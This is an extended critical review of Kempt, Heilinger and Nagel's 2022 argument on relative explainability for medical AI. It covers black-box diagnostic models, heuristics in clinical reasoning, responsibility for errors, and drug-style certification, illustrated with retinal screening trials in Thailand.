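# Relative explainability: Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel on whether medical AI should be held to a higher standard than doctors

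## The dispute over explainable medical AI before 2022

Explainability is the degree to which someone can say how and why a system or person reached a decision. The dispute over explainable medical AI was already several years old when Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel published *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making* (2022). They ask how much explainability a medical AI needs before doctors may responsibly use it, and whether AI should have to meet a higher standard than doctors do. They argue that the way doctors actually decide should set the baseline, that AI needs somewhat more than this because someone has to answer for its mistakes, and that certification and usable output can provide the additional explainability.

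### Diagnostic AI and the black box

Much of the dispute concerned software that reads medical images. One example is IDx-DR, which screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the retina. Holm describes how it works in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare*. A doctor uploads photographs of the patient's retinas, and if the images are good enough, the software either reports more than mild retinopathy and recommends referral to a specialist, or reports a negative result and recommends screening again in twelve months. Other systems work alongside a specialist. At Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, a model processes all of the hospital's roughly 50,000 screening mammograms each year and passes its findings to the radiologist, according to Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*.

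In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch cite some of the results that made people take medical AI seriously. One program, trained on 14,884 retinal scans, made the wrong referral in 5.5% of cases, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists in the study. The gap shrank considerably when the specialists could also see the patient histories and notes they would normally use.

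Older medical software followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. In deep learning, developers instead build a network of simple connected units in many layers and feed it images already labelled with the right answer. A training procedure adjusts the strength of each connection, called its weight, until the network's outputs match the labels. The developers then test the network on new images whose answers they know. Nobody writes the rule the network ends up with. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) point out in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that neither the operator nor the developer knows in advance how the network will handle a new case.

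An AI system can be hard to understand even when its weights are not secret. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, imagine an image classifier that takes 1,200 inputs, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀, each standing for the colour of a pixel. The classifier combines some of them into a feature such as x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, which helps determine its answer. The formula is exact, but it means nothing to someone looking at the picture. Such a system is a black box in the sense that its users know its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other.

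Explainable AI, or XAI, is research that tries to make such decisions understandable. Some of it aims to build models simple enough to follow directly. Much of it produces post-hoc explanations, which use a separate method to explain an opaque model's output afterwards. A heat map, for example, colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the output. Another kind of explanation identifies a change that would have altered the result. An insurer's program might tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. Because a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, it may be wrong about the model it describes.

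### Reasons to demand an explanation

The demand for explainability had official backing early on. In 2018, Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed a principle of "explicability" alongside the four familiar principles of medical ethics (do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy, be just). By this they meant that people should be able to understand how a system works and that someone should answer for how it works. Kempt and colleagues note that the European Union's expert group on AI included explainability and transparency in its 2019 guidelines for "trustworthy AI". A British House of Lords committee had gone further in 2018. As quoted by Zerilli and colleagues, it found it unacceptable to deploy any system that substantially affects someone's life unless the system can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if that meant holding back neural networks. The committee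 thought regulators should be able to insist on more transparent systems even if these were somewhat less accurate.

These are principles, and a sceptic can ask what they rest on. Ethicists writing about medicine offered several answers.

In 2019, Rosalind McDougall examined Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments for individual patients. She argued that the best treatment depends partly on what the patient values. With the same terminal disease, one person chooses palliative care and another wants more chemotherapy. Watson, she said, ranked everyone's options by length of life without making this plain, so patients' own priorities were considered only after the ranking was made. She concluded that such systems risk bringing back paternalism, with the computer taking over the role doctors once had. Kempt and colleagues cite her as a critic of unexplainable AI, which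 is slightly inaccurate, because a perfectly transparent program with the same fixed ranking would do much the same harm. Her remedy is to design systems that rank treatments by each patient's values, and explanation helps only insofar as it reveals the value behind the ranking.

In *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Grote and Berens (2020) consider the doctor's position. They accept that learning algorithms may make diagnosis more accurate, but argue that using them involves trade-offs in what clinicians can know and justify. Suppose a doctor reads a scan as benign and the program flags it as malignant. If a colleague disagreed with her, she could ask what he had seen and use his answer to decide how far to trust him. The program gives her no grounds to weigh, so she cannot tell how far to rely on it in this case. If she defers to it, it is hard to say in what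 sense the diagnosis is hers, or why she should take the blame for it.

Bjerring and Busch, whose paper appeared in 2020, turn this into a conflict of duties. Their argument runs roughly:

1. AI systems will come to surpass doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge.
2. A doctor who knows of a source superior on all these counts ought, other things being equal, to adopt its verdict.
3. Many of these systems will be black boxes, so the doctor can neither learn the grounds of the verdict nor pass them on.
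4. Patient-centred medicine requires doctor and patient to decide together, on shared information and after shared deliberation.

A doctor who does what (2) requires will then fall short of (4), and the patient's decision will be less informed than good practice demands. Bjerring and Busch acknowledge that (1) is an assumption about future systems, and they allow exceptions to (2), for example if patients have a right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis. They do not resolve the conflict. The step from (3) to (4) is the most open to attack, because informed consent may not require the grounds of a diagnosis, only the diagnosis itself, some idea of how often it is wrong, and a frank account of the options.

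### Reasons to settle for tested accuracy

Kempt and colleagues include the philosopher Alex John London among those who want explainability to count for less. Of the arguments they cite, his, from 2019, draws most directly on medicine. London starts from how little medicine knows about causes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and lithium for mood disorders for half a century while its mechanism remained uncertain. Theories that did seem to explain things have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. London argues that where causal knowledge is this patchy, careful testing is a better guide than explanation,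 and that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to follow exposes patients to missed diagnoses and needless tests. He concludes that a blanket demand for explainable systems is unfounded and may do harm.

London also responds to an example the other side often cites. A neural network trained on the records of pneumonia patients ranked those with asthma as less likely to die than the general population. This was true in the records because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, but using the ranking to decide who could safely go home would have put those patients in grave danger. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the problem, preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could see and correct. London answers that the network was right about who dies under standard care, which was the question its data could settle, and that the mistake would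 be to use it for a different question. London argues that regulators should approve a program only for the specific tasks on which it has passed tests, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

That seems right but incomplete, because a test on more records from the same hospitals would have counted the asthma pattern as a success. Catching it requires either a model that someone can read or a trial of the program in its intended use. London does ask for such trials, so his position is consistent, but it requires more than the word "accuracy" suggests.

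Zerilli and colleagues question whether the people with whom critics compare algorithms are transparent at all. A loan officer may form a view of an applicant in the first few seconds, based on grooming and dress. Judges are about as susceptible to prejudicial publicity as jurors. People often mistake their own motives and make up reasons afterwards, and their listeners readily accept poor explanations. In a 1978 experiment, people in a photocopier queue were more willing to let someone push in who said "because I have to make copies" than someone who gave no reason.

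They borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to describe the kind of explanation people give. Dennett distinguishes physical explanations, which cite what a thing is made of, from design explanations, which cite how its parts work together, and intentional explanations, which cite beliefs and desires. An intentional explanation might be that Mary stayed home on Saturday because she had overspent and is saving for a house, and nobody would also ask for the state of her neurons. They argue that such reasons are enough to justify human decisions, including a judge's, and that algorithms can supply counterparts by disclosing how much each factor counted or what would have changed the outcome. In their view, demanding the inner workings as well, from machines alone, is a double standard that may keep better tools out of the fields with most to gain from them.

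In a later rebuttal, *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument of Zerilli and colleagues to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. This summary is blunter than the original. Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation and dispute only the form it should take. They also accept that a stricter standard would probably be justified for machines that were much more accurate and much less discriminatory than people. Otherwise, they think the standard should depend on how much is at stake. Their evidence comes mostly from courts, lenders and psychology laboratories, so applying it to a radiologist takes some extrapolation.

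Their proposal also needs post-hoc explanations to be accurate, and Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, deny that anyone is in a position to know this. If a method P explains a diagnostic program A by producing an appealing heat map, we would have to understand P to have reason to believe that the map shows what happened inside A. But P is opaque too, so the explanation only moves the problem from A to P.

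Durán and Jongsma propose to base trust on reliabilism, the view that a belief can be justified by coming from a reliable process even if the believer cannot explain the process. Developers and doctors can establish reliability from outside by checking results against known answers and experimental data, testing whether they hold up when the model's assumptions change, and reviewing the process's track record and experts' assessments of it. If a program for calculating chemotherapy doses passes, staff are justified in believing its results. The formal claim is that the next results are more likely to be trustworthy if a reliable process produced the earlier ones than if an unreliable process got lucky. This comparison sets no threshold for how reliable a process must be. Durán and Jongsma also waver about transparency, writing in the paper's abstract that their account "does not require"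 it but later calling it "necessary, although not sufficient" for reliability.

They argue that a justified belief in an algorithm's result does not by itself justify acting on it. For example, when a program reliably detects that a premature baby is at raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, some doctors will give antibiotics at once, while others will wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups trust the prediction and put safety first. They conclude that people have to stay involved in the decision, and that the doctor has to explain the choice of treatments to the family, which she can do without explaining the algorithm. They answer the fear of paternalism in the same way, arguing that the problem is a lack of choice, which full transparency would not fix. Their argument about responsibility is less convincing. Doctors do answer for results from MRI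 scanners they cannot fully explain, but somebody can explain an MRI scanner. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of the case compelling but still saw reasons for fear, beginning with the gap between believing a result and acting on it.

### A defence of the double standard

Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that machines face a higher standard than people and argue that in some situations they should. (They call any higher demand a "double standard", justified or not; Kempt and colleagues later reserve the term for unjustified ones.) Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's automatic stability system relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. One can explain this from the intentional stance by saying that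 the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply, but engineers need to know about the sensor failure to prevent another crash.

The argument they build on this has three premises. First, an adequate explanation of a machine's failure has to reach its design. Second, engineers can often give such an explanation for an algorithm, but nobody can yet give one for a human brain. Third, consequential decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at reasonable cost, especially where people chose the design and so bear responsibility for it. They conclude that algorithms should meet the higher standard by default, with exceptions where, for instance, it would block a breakthrough. They thus argue that algorithms have more potential for transparency than people, a position that Zerilli and colleagues had said they knew of nobody defending.

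They also argue that some systems, even when they work properly, cannot be explained in the way people explain their decisions, so one can only demand an explanation of their design. On Dennett's account, ascribing a belief to a machine is worthwhile only if it helps to predict what the machine will do. No belief that anyone could put into words corresponds to a formula such as x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅. A heat map may offer an approximation, but checking that it is faithful would require access to the system's workings, and the map was needed because that access was missing.

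Günther and Kasirzadeh's objection to post-hoc explanation is close to Durán and Jongsma's, but they would ask for more of the inner workings, whereas Durán and Jongsma would stop asking for them and test the results. The aircraft example makes explaining the inner workings look easier than it is, because engineers had designed the control software by hand and could read it, and the explanation pointed to a part they could replace. For a misread mammogram, the design-level explanation may be a very long list of weights, which would meet the demand but help neither the radiologist nor the patient.

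The comparison with doctors also settles less than either side wants about what we may demand of AI. Doctors' decisions are opaque too, but that might be a reason to ask less of AI, a reason to ask more of doctors, or a limitation we tolerate in people but need not build into machines.

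## The 2022 argument: judging AI by how doctors really decide

Kempt and colleagues start by asking what explanations are good for. They sort explanations by benefit because they think many arguments about explainable AI conflate several benefits. Other writers had sorted explanations by kind, for example separating those that trace causes from those constructed after the fact. Kempt and colleagues name four benefits and do not claim that the list is complete.

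### Four goods of explanation

The "preconditional" good is that experts understand their tools, which seems right even before anyone considers the consequences. To isolate it, Kempt and colleagues imagine an oracle whose diagnoses are never wrong. Doctors would have no practical need to know how it worked, but people would still want to know, partly from curiosity and partly because the oracle must have access to knowledge worth sharing. "Preconditional" seems too strong a word, though, since nobody would leave patients undiagnosed until someone had explained the oracle. Hospitals also already divide this kind of expertise. A radiologist who cannot explain the MRI scanner can ask its operator, but there is no equivalent technician to ask about AI.

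Explanations have instrumental value because they help people find a machine's errors and biases and adapt it to new conditions. The example is an eye-screening program from Google that did well in the laboratory but worse in real clinics, where even the indoor lighting affected it. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, review the arguments on both sides and quote an account of what seems to be the same case, in which poor lighting in a hospital in Thailand produced many images that the program could not grade. They think such failures reflect the quality of a program and its training data, which outsiders can judge if developers are open about how they built and tested it. Explaining each output would not guarantee that the program works elsewhere, because a wrong answer can come with a sensible-sounding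 explanation. The lighting problem supports their view, since staff could see the program rejecting images without knowing how it worked.

Explanations are also a "conditional" good, meaning that informed consent and responsibility depend on them. Most of the later argument relies on this point. Most patients never ask how a diagnostic machine works, but Kempt and colleagues think it matters that somebody could tell them. With current AI nobody can, although the need is greater because the program may supply a preliminary diagnosis, whereas older devices supplied only evidence. A doctor who has to answer for her decision should also be able to say what part the program played in it.

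The last good is democratic. If people know which data the developers used, where the data came from and how the training went, they can debate whether the program is acceptable. Medicine has a history of racial and gender bias, and its records probably reflect it. This good depends less on explaining outputs than the others do. A company could fully document the training data for a network nobody can understand, or build a readable model on records it keeps secret.

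### Absolute and relative explainability

Kempt and colleagues defend relative explainability, the view that we can settle how explainable AI needs to be only by comparing it with other ways of making and explaining the same decisions. For a diagnosis, that means comparing it with doctors. They contrast this with the absolute view, that AI needs to be explainable "no matter what", which can easily seem right given the four goods in explainability's favour. They attribute the absolute view to McDougall, to Grote and Berens, and to Bjerring and Busch.

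Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel think a fuller explanation is worth having whatever doctors do, and they want people to keep working towards it. But how much explanation to require before doctors may use a program depends on the comparison with doctors. If a program can give only a sketchy account of why it flagged a scan, that is a defect in any case, but it is a reason to keep the program out of the clinic only if the patient would otherwise get something better. Without the comparison, critics may discredit a promising technology, or regulators may slow it down, for missing a level of explanation that doctors do not reach either.

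Kempt and his co-authors apply the label "absolute" too widely. Bjerring and Busch took their demand from patient-centred medicine, which sets a standard for doctors whether or not they use computers. They too were comparing AI with doctors, but their standard was what doctors ought to do, whereas Kempt and his co-authors look at what doctors actually do.

Later writers use "absolute" and "relative" differently. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, reviewed 44 papers and found 30 that set an absolute standard and 14 that set a relative one. By "absolute" they mean that the standard is the same in every context, however low it is, so the 30 include many papers that require only openness about risks and benefits. Only 13 of the 44 required explainable models or post-hoc explanations in every context. Some relative standards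 depended on the risks of the decision or on the values of patients and doctors. Only six papers tied the standard to current practice or the available alternatives, as relative explainability does. The 2022 paper is not among the 44, and Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt cite it only for the point that explainability comes in degrees.

### How doctors decide

If doctors are to be the benchmark, we need to know how well they explain themselves. Kempt and colleagues ask whether a doctor has reasons for her diagnosis that she could give. They set aside how well she talks to patients, because that varies with personality and a nurse can do it for her.

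Ideally a doctor would deduce the diagnosis from established rules about which causes produce which symptoms, but she seldom has the time or the information. A typical consultation lasts about 11 minutes, with less than two minutes available for looking up reliable information, according to *Rational decision making in medicine*. The economist Herbert Simon used the term "bounded rationality" for how people decide under such limits, looking for a solution that is good enough because the best one is out of reach. Often they use a heuristic, a shortcut that reaches a decision from part of the available information. Kempt and his co-authors argue that medicine accepts heuristics because nothing else is practicable when a decision is urgent and because the results are still reliable. There is some evidence that doctors do work this way. *Clinical Reasoning in the Real World Is Mediated by Bounded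 Rationality* (2010) found that clinicians frequently used simple heuristics to form and confirm a hypothesis, and contrasted this with the lists of criteria in official diagnostic guidelines.

The 2022 paper contains no worked example of a medical heuristic, but one of its sources does. Marewski and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Heuristic decision making in medicine*, describe a hospital in rural Michigan where doctors had to decide which patients with severe chest pain belonged in the coronary care unit. They sent about 90% of them there, and only about a quarter of those had actually had a heart attack. The unit became overcrowded and care got worse. Researchers first gave the doctors a chart of some 50 probabilities and a pocket calculator for working out each patient's risk. Then two researchers, Green and Mehr, replaced this with at most three questions:

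1. Does the electrocardiogram show a particular anomaly, a change in what cardiologists call the ST segment? If so, the patient goes to the coronary care unit.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it is not, the patient goes to a regular bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any of five other risk factors? If so, the patient goes to the coronary care unit, and otherwise to a regular bed.

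A procedure of this kind with *n* yes-or-no questions has *n* + 1 possible endings, so this one has four. A full tree, with all three questions answered for every patient, would have 2³, or eight. Green and Mehr's version leaves out most of what the doctor could find out, and a patient with the anomaly goes to the unit regardless of any other findings. It still sent more of the right patients to the unit, and fewer of the wrong ones, than either the doctors or the calculator.

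A doctor who used this procedure could explain why she looked at the electrocardiogram first and why she stopped there, but that would not explain what was wrong with the patient's heart. Kempt and colleagues say the same of heuristics in general: the doctor explains how she decided without explaining the decision itself. If that is good enough for doctors, they argue, nobody should measure AI against the ideal deduction.

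The three questions are an awkward precedent for a black box, though, because anyone can follow every step, even if they leave out information. Marewski and Gigerenzer count transparency among the main advantages of heuristics. They also deny that heuristics are generally less accurate than complex methods, because a complex model can fit chance patterns in old cases and then do worse on new patients. Kempt and his co-authors describe a trade-off in which doctors give up some explanation and a little accuracy for speed. The Michigan doctors didn't have to give up either explanation or accuracy. The calculator was harder to follow than the three questions. According to *The power of simplicity*, it made better allocations than the doctors did, but they disliked it because they did not understand it.

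An experienced doctor's hunch is a closer precedent for black-box AI. Kempt and colleagues mention ideas that seem to come from nowhere and educated guesses that we trust because the guesser has a good record. In *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge* (2012), Luchins argues that medicine depends on implicit knowledge that doctors can acquire only through years of experience. A researcher quoted in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview studies, called clinicians "black boxes too".

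But Kempt and his co-authors also write that we expect doctors to know which heuristics they use and to explain them on request, and a doctor cannot do that with a hunch. So the baseline is less definite than it looks. A deep network falls short if the baseline is a rule that the doctor can state. It may well match a hunch, but if that is the baseline, doctors regularly fall short of what we supposedly expect of them. The comparison works best if giving grounds for trusting a process is enough to count as "explaining the process". A doctor can then justify her method without explaining the result, by saying that she relied on her experience with similar cases or on a program with a certain record in tests.

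### A heuristic the doctor cannot drop

The argument so far favours asking less of AI, and Kempt and colleagues conclude that current, often unstated, requirements should be lowered. But they argue that the requirements should stay higher than those for doctors, because of responsibility for mistakes.

When a hospital reviews a misdiagnosis, it weighs the doctor's decision and her explanation of it. If she used a heuristic, she chose to forgo a fuller investigation, and she could have ordered other tests if she judged the result unreliable. Because she had this choice, she can fairly answer for the outcome. AI is like a heuristic in that it gives a fast and fairly reliable answer without a full explanation. But Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel hold that the doctor cannot opt out of using AI, because the program usually produces the data from which her diagnosis starts. Her choice therefore cannot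 be what makes her responsible. If she is to answer for the program's mistakes at all, she needs to understand how it works and how its errors arise. For example, a program might give too much weight to a patient's gender because of its training data, and a doctor who could not notice this could not have prevented the misdiagnosis. So AI has to be more explainable than a heuristic that a doctor chooses. They add that doctors cannot meet this requirement on their own and that it has to be addressed when a hospital or regulator first approves a program for clinical use, which leads to their proposal about certification.

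The argument depends mostly on the premise about opting out, which is true of only some systems. It fits a screening program that reads retinal photographs with no specialist present, but it fits less well when a radiologist reads the mammogram herself and gets the program's findings alongside. Blackman and Veerapen complain that many arguments for explainability treat using clinical AI as if it meant relying on it exclusively. Their complaint is about the literature as a whole, but it applies here. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel have argued elsewhere, as Freyer and colleagues note, that a doctor may responsibly disagree with an AI system if she gives reasons, and she could hardly do that if she had no way to set its answer aside.

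The premise has a better defence, which the paper does not use. If Bjerring and Busch are right that a doctor ought to defer to a source she knows to be superior, she may be formally free to ignore a very good program but at fault whenever she does so and turns out to be wrong. She could still ignore it, but the pressure to follow it would make her use of the program less freely chosen.

Even if the premise holds, explanation may not be the remedy. A doctor who understands that a program gives too much weight to gender can protect her patient only if she is allowed to disregard its answer. Understanding helps someone who had no say over whether the program ran only if they can still reject a particular result. Otherwise, it just makes the mistake easier to see. If the problem is a lack of choice, hospitals could also restore that choice, for instance by guaranteeing a second reading by a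 person.

A further difficulty is that doctors cannot realistically opt out of laboratory data either, and nobody asks them to explain how a blood analyser works. Kempt and colleagues accept this and compare introducing AI to introducing a new blood test. But then the lack of an opt-out does not by itself show that doctors need more explanation. It may show only that whoever approved the tool is responsible for it.

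### A higher standard and a double standard

Kempt and colleagues insist that the higher standard they set for AI is not a double standard. This is partly a matter of wording. They use "double standard" only for unjustified demands, so the advice to avoid double standards is right by definition.

Other philosophers reach similar conclusions but describe them differently. Günther and Kasirzadeh say that a double standard is justified. Hill, who was answering Zerilli and colleagues rather than the 2022 paper, says that AI should meet a higher standard but that "there is no double standard". He argues that people's opaque thought processes are fairly uniform and stable because they evolved slowly in similar environments, while those of AI systems are diverse and change quickly. If there were new kinds of humans whose minds varied as much, he says, we should not trust them with our decisions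 either. On his view, the same standard applies to humans and AI, and opaque AI does worse on it.

The three positions differ in more than their labels. Each gives a different reason for asking more of AI, and these reasons lead to different demands. If the problem is that doctors cannot opt out, a program that a doctor can freely ignore needs to be no more explainable than her own rules of thumb. That freedom would not be enough for Hill, since the program's opaque processes might still be unfamiliar and unsafe. It would not be enough for Günther and Kasirzadeh either, because their reason is that people are responsible for what they design. In a footnote, they mention another possible reason without developing it, which is that people have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive questions about how they think, and machines do not.

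They also disagree about who has to justify what. For Kempt and colleagues, anyone who asks more of AI than of medical staff must justify it. Under Günther and Kasirzadeh's default, anyone who wants an exception to the higher standard must justify it. When neither side has a strong argument, the program can be used under the first rule but not under the second. The 2022 paper takes a real position here on whether AI should meet a higher standard than doctors. The argument from responsibility gives a reason for asking more of AI, but no way to measure how much more.

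### What medicine accepts and what it merely tolerates

The argument also depends on what it means for medicine to "accept" the way doctors decide. Kempt and colleagues apply the word to heuristics, which they defend as practicable and reliable. They also apply it to bias, wandering attention and chance differences in doctors' training, which affect how well a doctor can explain a diagnosis. They concede that these influences are "not normatively justified" but still count them as part of the baseline. Only the heuristics belong in it, because hospitals' tolerance of tired or prejudiced doctors does not justify tolerating a biased program.

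The Michigan hospital shows how poor an accepted practice can be. Marewski and Gigerenzer suggest that doctors there sent so many patients to coronary care because they feared lawsuits. This made sense for the doctors but harmed patients. A program that matched that hospital's usual practice would have met a very low standard. Some doctors are aware of the problem. One told the interviewers for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that "Many things, we believe we do correctly as physicians, are perhaps flawed." A clinician quoted in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* said of colleagues' work that "they don't question us". The reviewers connect this remark with the view that insisting on explainability may hold AI back, but the remark could equally be a reason to start questioning doctors.

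The excuses may not apply to AI either. We let a doctor in an emergency department take shortcuts because she has minutes to decide and a limited memory. Developers of a diagnostic program have months or years, and they can choose what kind of model to build. An opaque model may still be the best they can build, but the doctor's lack of time is not evidence for that.

Kempt and colleagues have a partial answer. They cite Gigerenzer in support of heuristics, but unlike him they keep the fully reasoned diagnosis as an ideal from which people can negotiate "discounts" for AI. Medical practice then shows how large a discount doctors already get, but whether it should be smaller remains open.

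Relative explainability is easiest to defend as a rule for choosing between the options a patient has. If the alternative to an opaque program is a doctor whose reasoning is just as hard to recover, rejecting the program for its opacity doesn't help the patient, whether or not the doctor's opacity is justified. But whether to accept the program then depends on which doctor the patient would otherwise see, if any. Kempt, Freyer and Nagel took up that problem later in 2022 in *Justice and the normative standards of explainability in healthcare* by distinguishing local from global standards.

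## Certification and interpretability in place of explanation, 2022 to 2026

Kempt and colleagues accept that hardly any doctor will understand a diagnostic program well enough to answer for its errors. They therefore move the demand for explanation to the point when a regulator or hospital decides whether to approve a program for clinical use. The program would have to be certifiable, meaning fit for approval on the basis of its tested accuracy, precision and reliability. Instead of an explanation, doctors and patients would get interpretable output, which Kempt and colleagues define as output that gives them the information they need to decide.

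### How the two parts should work

Kempt and colleagues want diagnostic AI to be certified in the way drugs are approved. Regulators approve a drug because of its effects on people in trials, and an account of its chemistry is useful but secondary. Doctors then prescribe it based on its known effects and side effects, which the manufacturer prints on the package insert. For diagnostic AI, testers would establish how reliable a program is, and something like a package insert would pass on the results. A doctor could then "outsource" questions of explainability to whoever approved the program. Kempt and colleagues, like Durán and Jongsma, appeal to reliabilism here.

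Approval under this scheme might still require some explanation, such as heat maps or other ways of inspecting a program's decisions, along with some openness about the training data. The authors ask for reliable precision and enough explanation to let doctors depend on the program. They don't say how much is enough, although that was the question they set out to answer.

They claim that the two parts together secure all four goods of explanation. Public and scientific debate about how much imprecision to accept should provide the democratic good. The package insert and usable output should provide the conditional good, on which consent and responsibility depend. Usable output should also partly provide the preconditional good, which is that experts understand their tools. They never say which part provides the instrumental good, which is finding and fixing errors. Testing can find some errors.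 For example, if a program gives too much weight to gender, testers may notice when they compare its error rates for men and women. But they will find only the errors they think to look for, and developers can't work out how to repair a program just from knowing that it does worse on women.

They argue that a program needs both certification and interpretability. If it is not certified, people who do not understand it could read whatever they like into its output. A program could also pass every test but, if it is not interpretable, still give results that are little use to a doctor and patient choosing a treatment.

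### Drugs and doctors as rival benchmarks

Relative explainability began as a comparison between medical AI and doctors, but the comparison is now with drugs. The argument is that medicine, to be coherent, should not demand more of a program than of other things it approves without fully explaining them. That is reasonable, but drugs and doctors are held to different standards. Drugs must pass trials before approval, while doctors qualify through training and examinations, with no trial of their diagnoses.

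Kempt and colleagues call their standard for AI "considerably higher" than the norm for doctors' explanations, but it is higher in a different respect. A package insert gives error rates, whereas a doctor's explanation gives grounds for a particular diagnosis. A program could have better evidence of accuracy than doctors do and still offer no grounds for its diagnoses. The argument from responsibility was that AI should be more explainable than a doctor's rules of thumb, but the proposal mostly leads to AI that is better tested. Better testing may well be the better thing to ask for, though it isn't what the argument supported.

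They add that nobody would want to certify an AI without being able to claim that it is better than people. Neither comparison supports this, because regulators can approve a drug that works no better than an existing one, and a program that only equals a specialist is valuable to a patient who would otherwise not see one.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), Cinà, Röber and colleagues, who do not cite the 2022 paper, reject the analogy with drugs. They point out that medicine already requires different levels of understanding for different tools. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways that someone has to control. They also doubt that medicine should be content with drugs it cannot explain. Kempt and colleagues had conceded that treatments and diagnostic tools differ in some ethically relevant ways, but thought the need for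 explanation was similar enough for the analogy to hold.

For the certifying institution, they draw on Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), which they describe as proposing a regulator for algorithms used in medical diagnosis. Tutt, a lawyer, in fact wanted a single American agency for dangerous algorithms of every kind, including those that drive cars, trade shares and screen job applicants. The agency would classify algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are and leave most of them alone. It could require the riskiest to meet a numerical standard before sale. The manufacturer of a self-driving car, for instance, might have to show with 95% confidence that the car would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The agency could also approve an algorithm for one use only, such as cruise control on highways, and penalise companies that marketed it without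 approval.

Tutt still saw a role for explanation alongside testing. He wanted the agency to work out standards for explainability too, and believed developers could often build explainability in from the start.

His history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows how much depends on what approval requires. In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing it for toxicity, and more than a hundred people died, most of them children. Congress responded in 1938 by giving the FDA power to review drugs before sale. But the law did not specify what evidence a company needed, and it let doctors hand out unapproved drugs as experiments. A manufacturer distributed tens of thousands of doses of thalidomide that way before its link to birth defects emerged. Strict rules on clinical trials came only after that. Certifying AI "like drugs"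 could therefore mean the rules of 1938 or the rules after thalidomide, and Kempt and colleagues specify no trial design or threshold that would show which they mean.

Others see risks in leaving everything to a regulator. The AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns that FDA-style oversight could turn into "check-box certification" and give industry a chance to capture the agency. Price's *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (2017) proposes that developers disclose enough information for hospitals, insurers and healthcare providers to keep evaluating a program alongside the FDA.

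### What tested accuracy certifies

Kempt and colleagues cite Google's eye-screening program in favour of explanation, but it also complicates their own proposal. Thailand had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry aimed to screen 60% of those patients every year. According to the technology site Fudzilla, the program already had a CE mark, a European approval that also covered Thailand, when Google first tried it in a real setting. It therefore had one form of certification before anyone knew how it would perform in a clinic.

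For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. They found that social and physical conditions there affected the program's performance, the nurses' work and the patients. Will Douglas Heaven, in a 2020 MIT Technology Review article that Kempt and colleagues cite, reported that the program rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. The program's accuracy on good photographs is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in a clinic that cannot reliably produce them.

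Later results were better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a prospective study in Thailand's national screening programme that compared the software with retina specialists who read the same patients' images.

| | Program | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity (share of sight-threatening cases caught) | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity (share of other patients correctly cleared) | 95.4% | 95.5% |
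| Share of positive results that were right | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.024), but the difference in overall accuracy was not (p = 0.17), so whether the program meets the demand for superiority depends on the measure. Most Thai patients will never see a specialist, and it would be odd to withhold the program from them because it was only as accurate as specialists are.

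Certification needs trials like this one, but even its figures do not carry over automatically to other places. Suppose the program keeps the same sensitivity and specificity and screens 1,000 people, of whom 200 have the disease. It will correctly flag about 183 of them and wrongly flag about 37 of the other 800, so about one alarm in six will be false. If only 50 have the disease, it will correctly flag about 46 and wrongly flag about 44, so nearly half the alarms will be false. A package insert for AI would have to include instructions for adjusting the figures to a doctor's own patients.

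Many approved programs have much less evidence to support them. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025. Most reached the market by a route that requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which is a lower standard than new drugs must meet. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 of these devices in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024) and found no published clinical validation data for 226 (43%). Some manufacturers may have run studies without publishing them, but doctors cannot consult unpublished results and the public cannot debate them. A package insert for a device without published data would therefore contain little clinical evidence.

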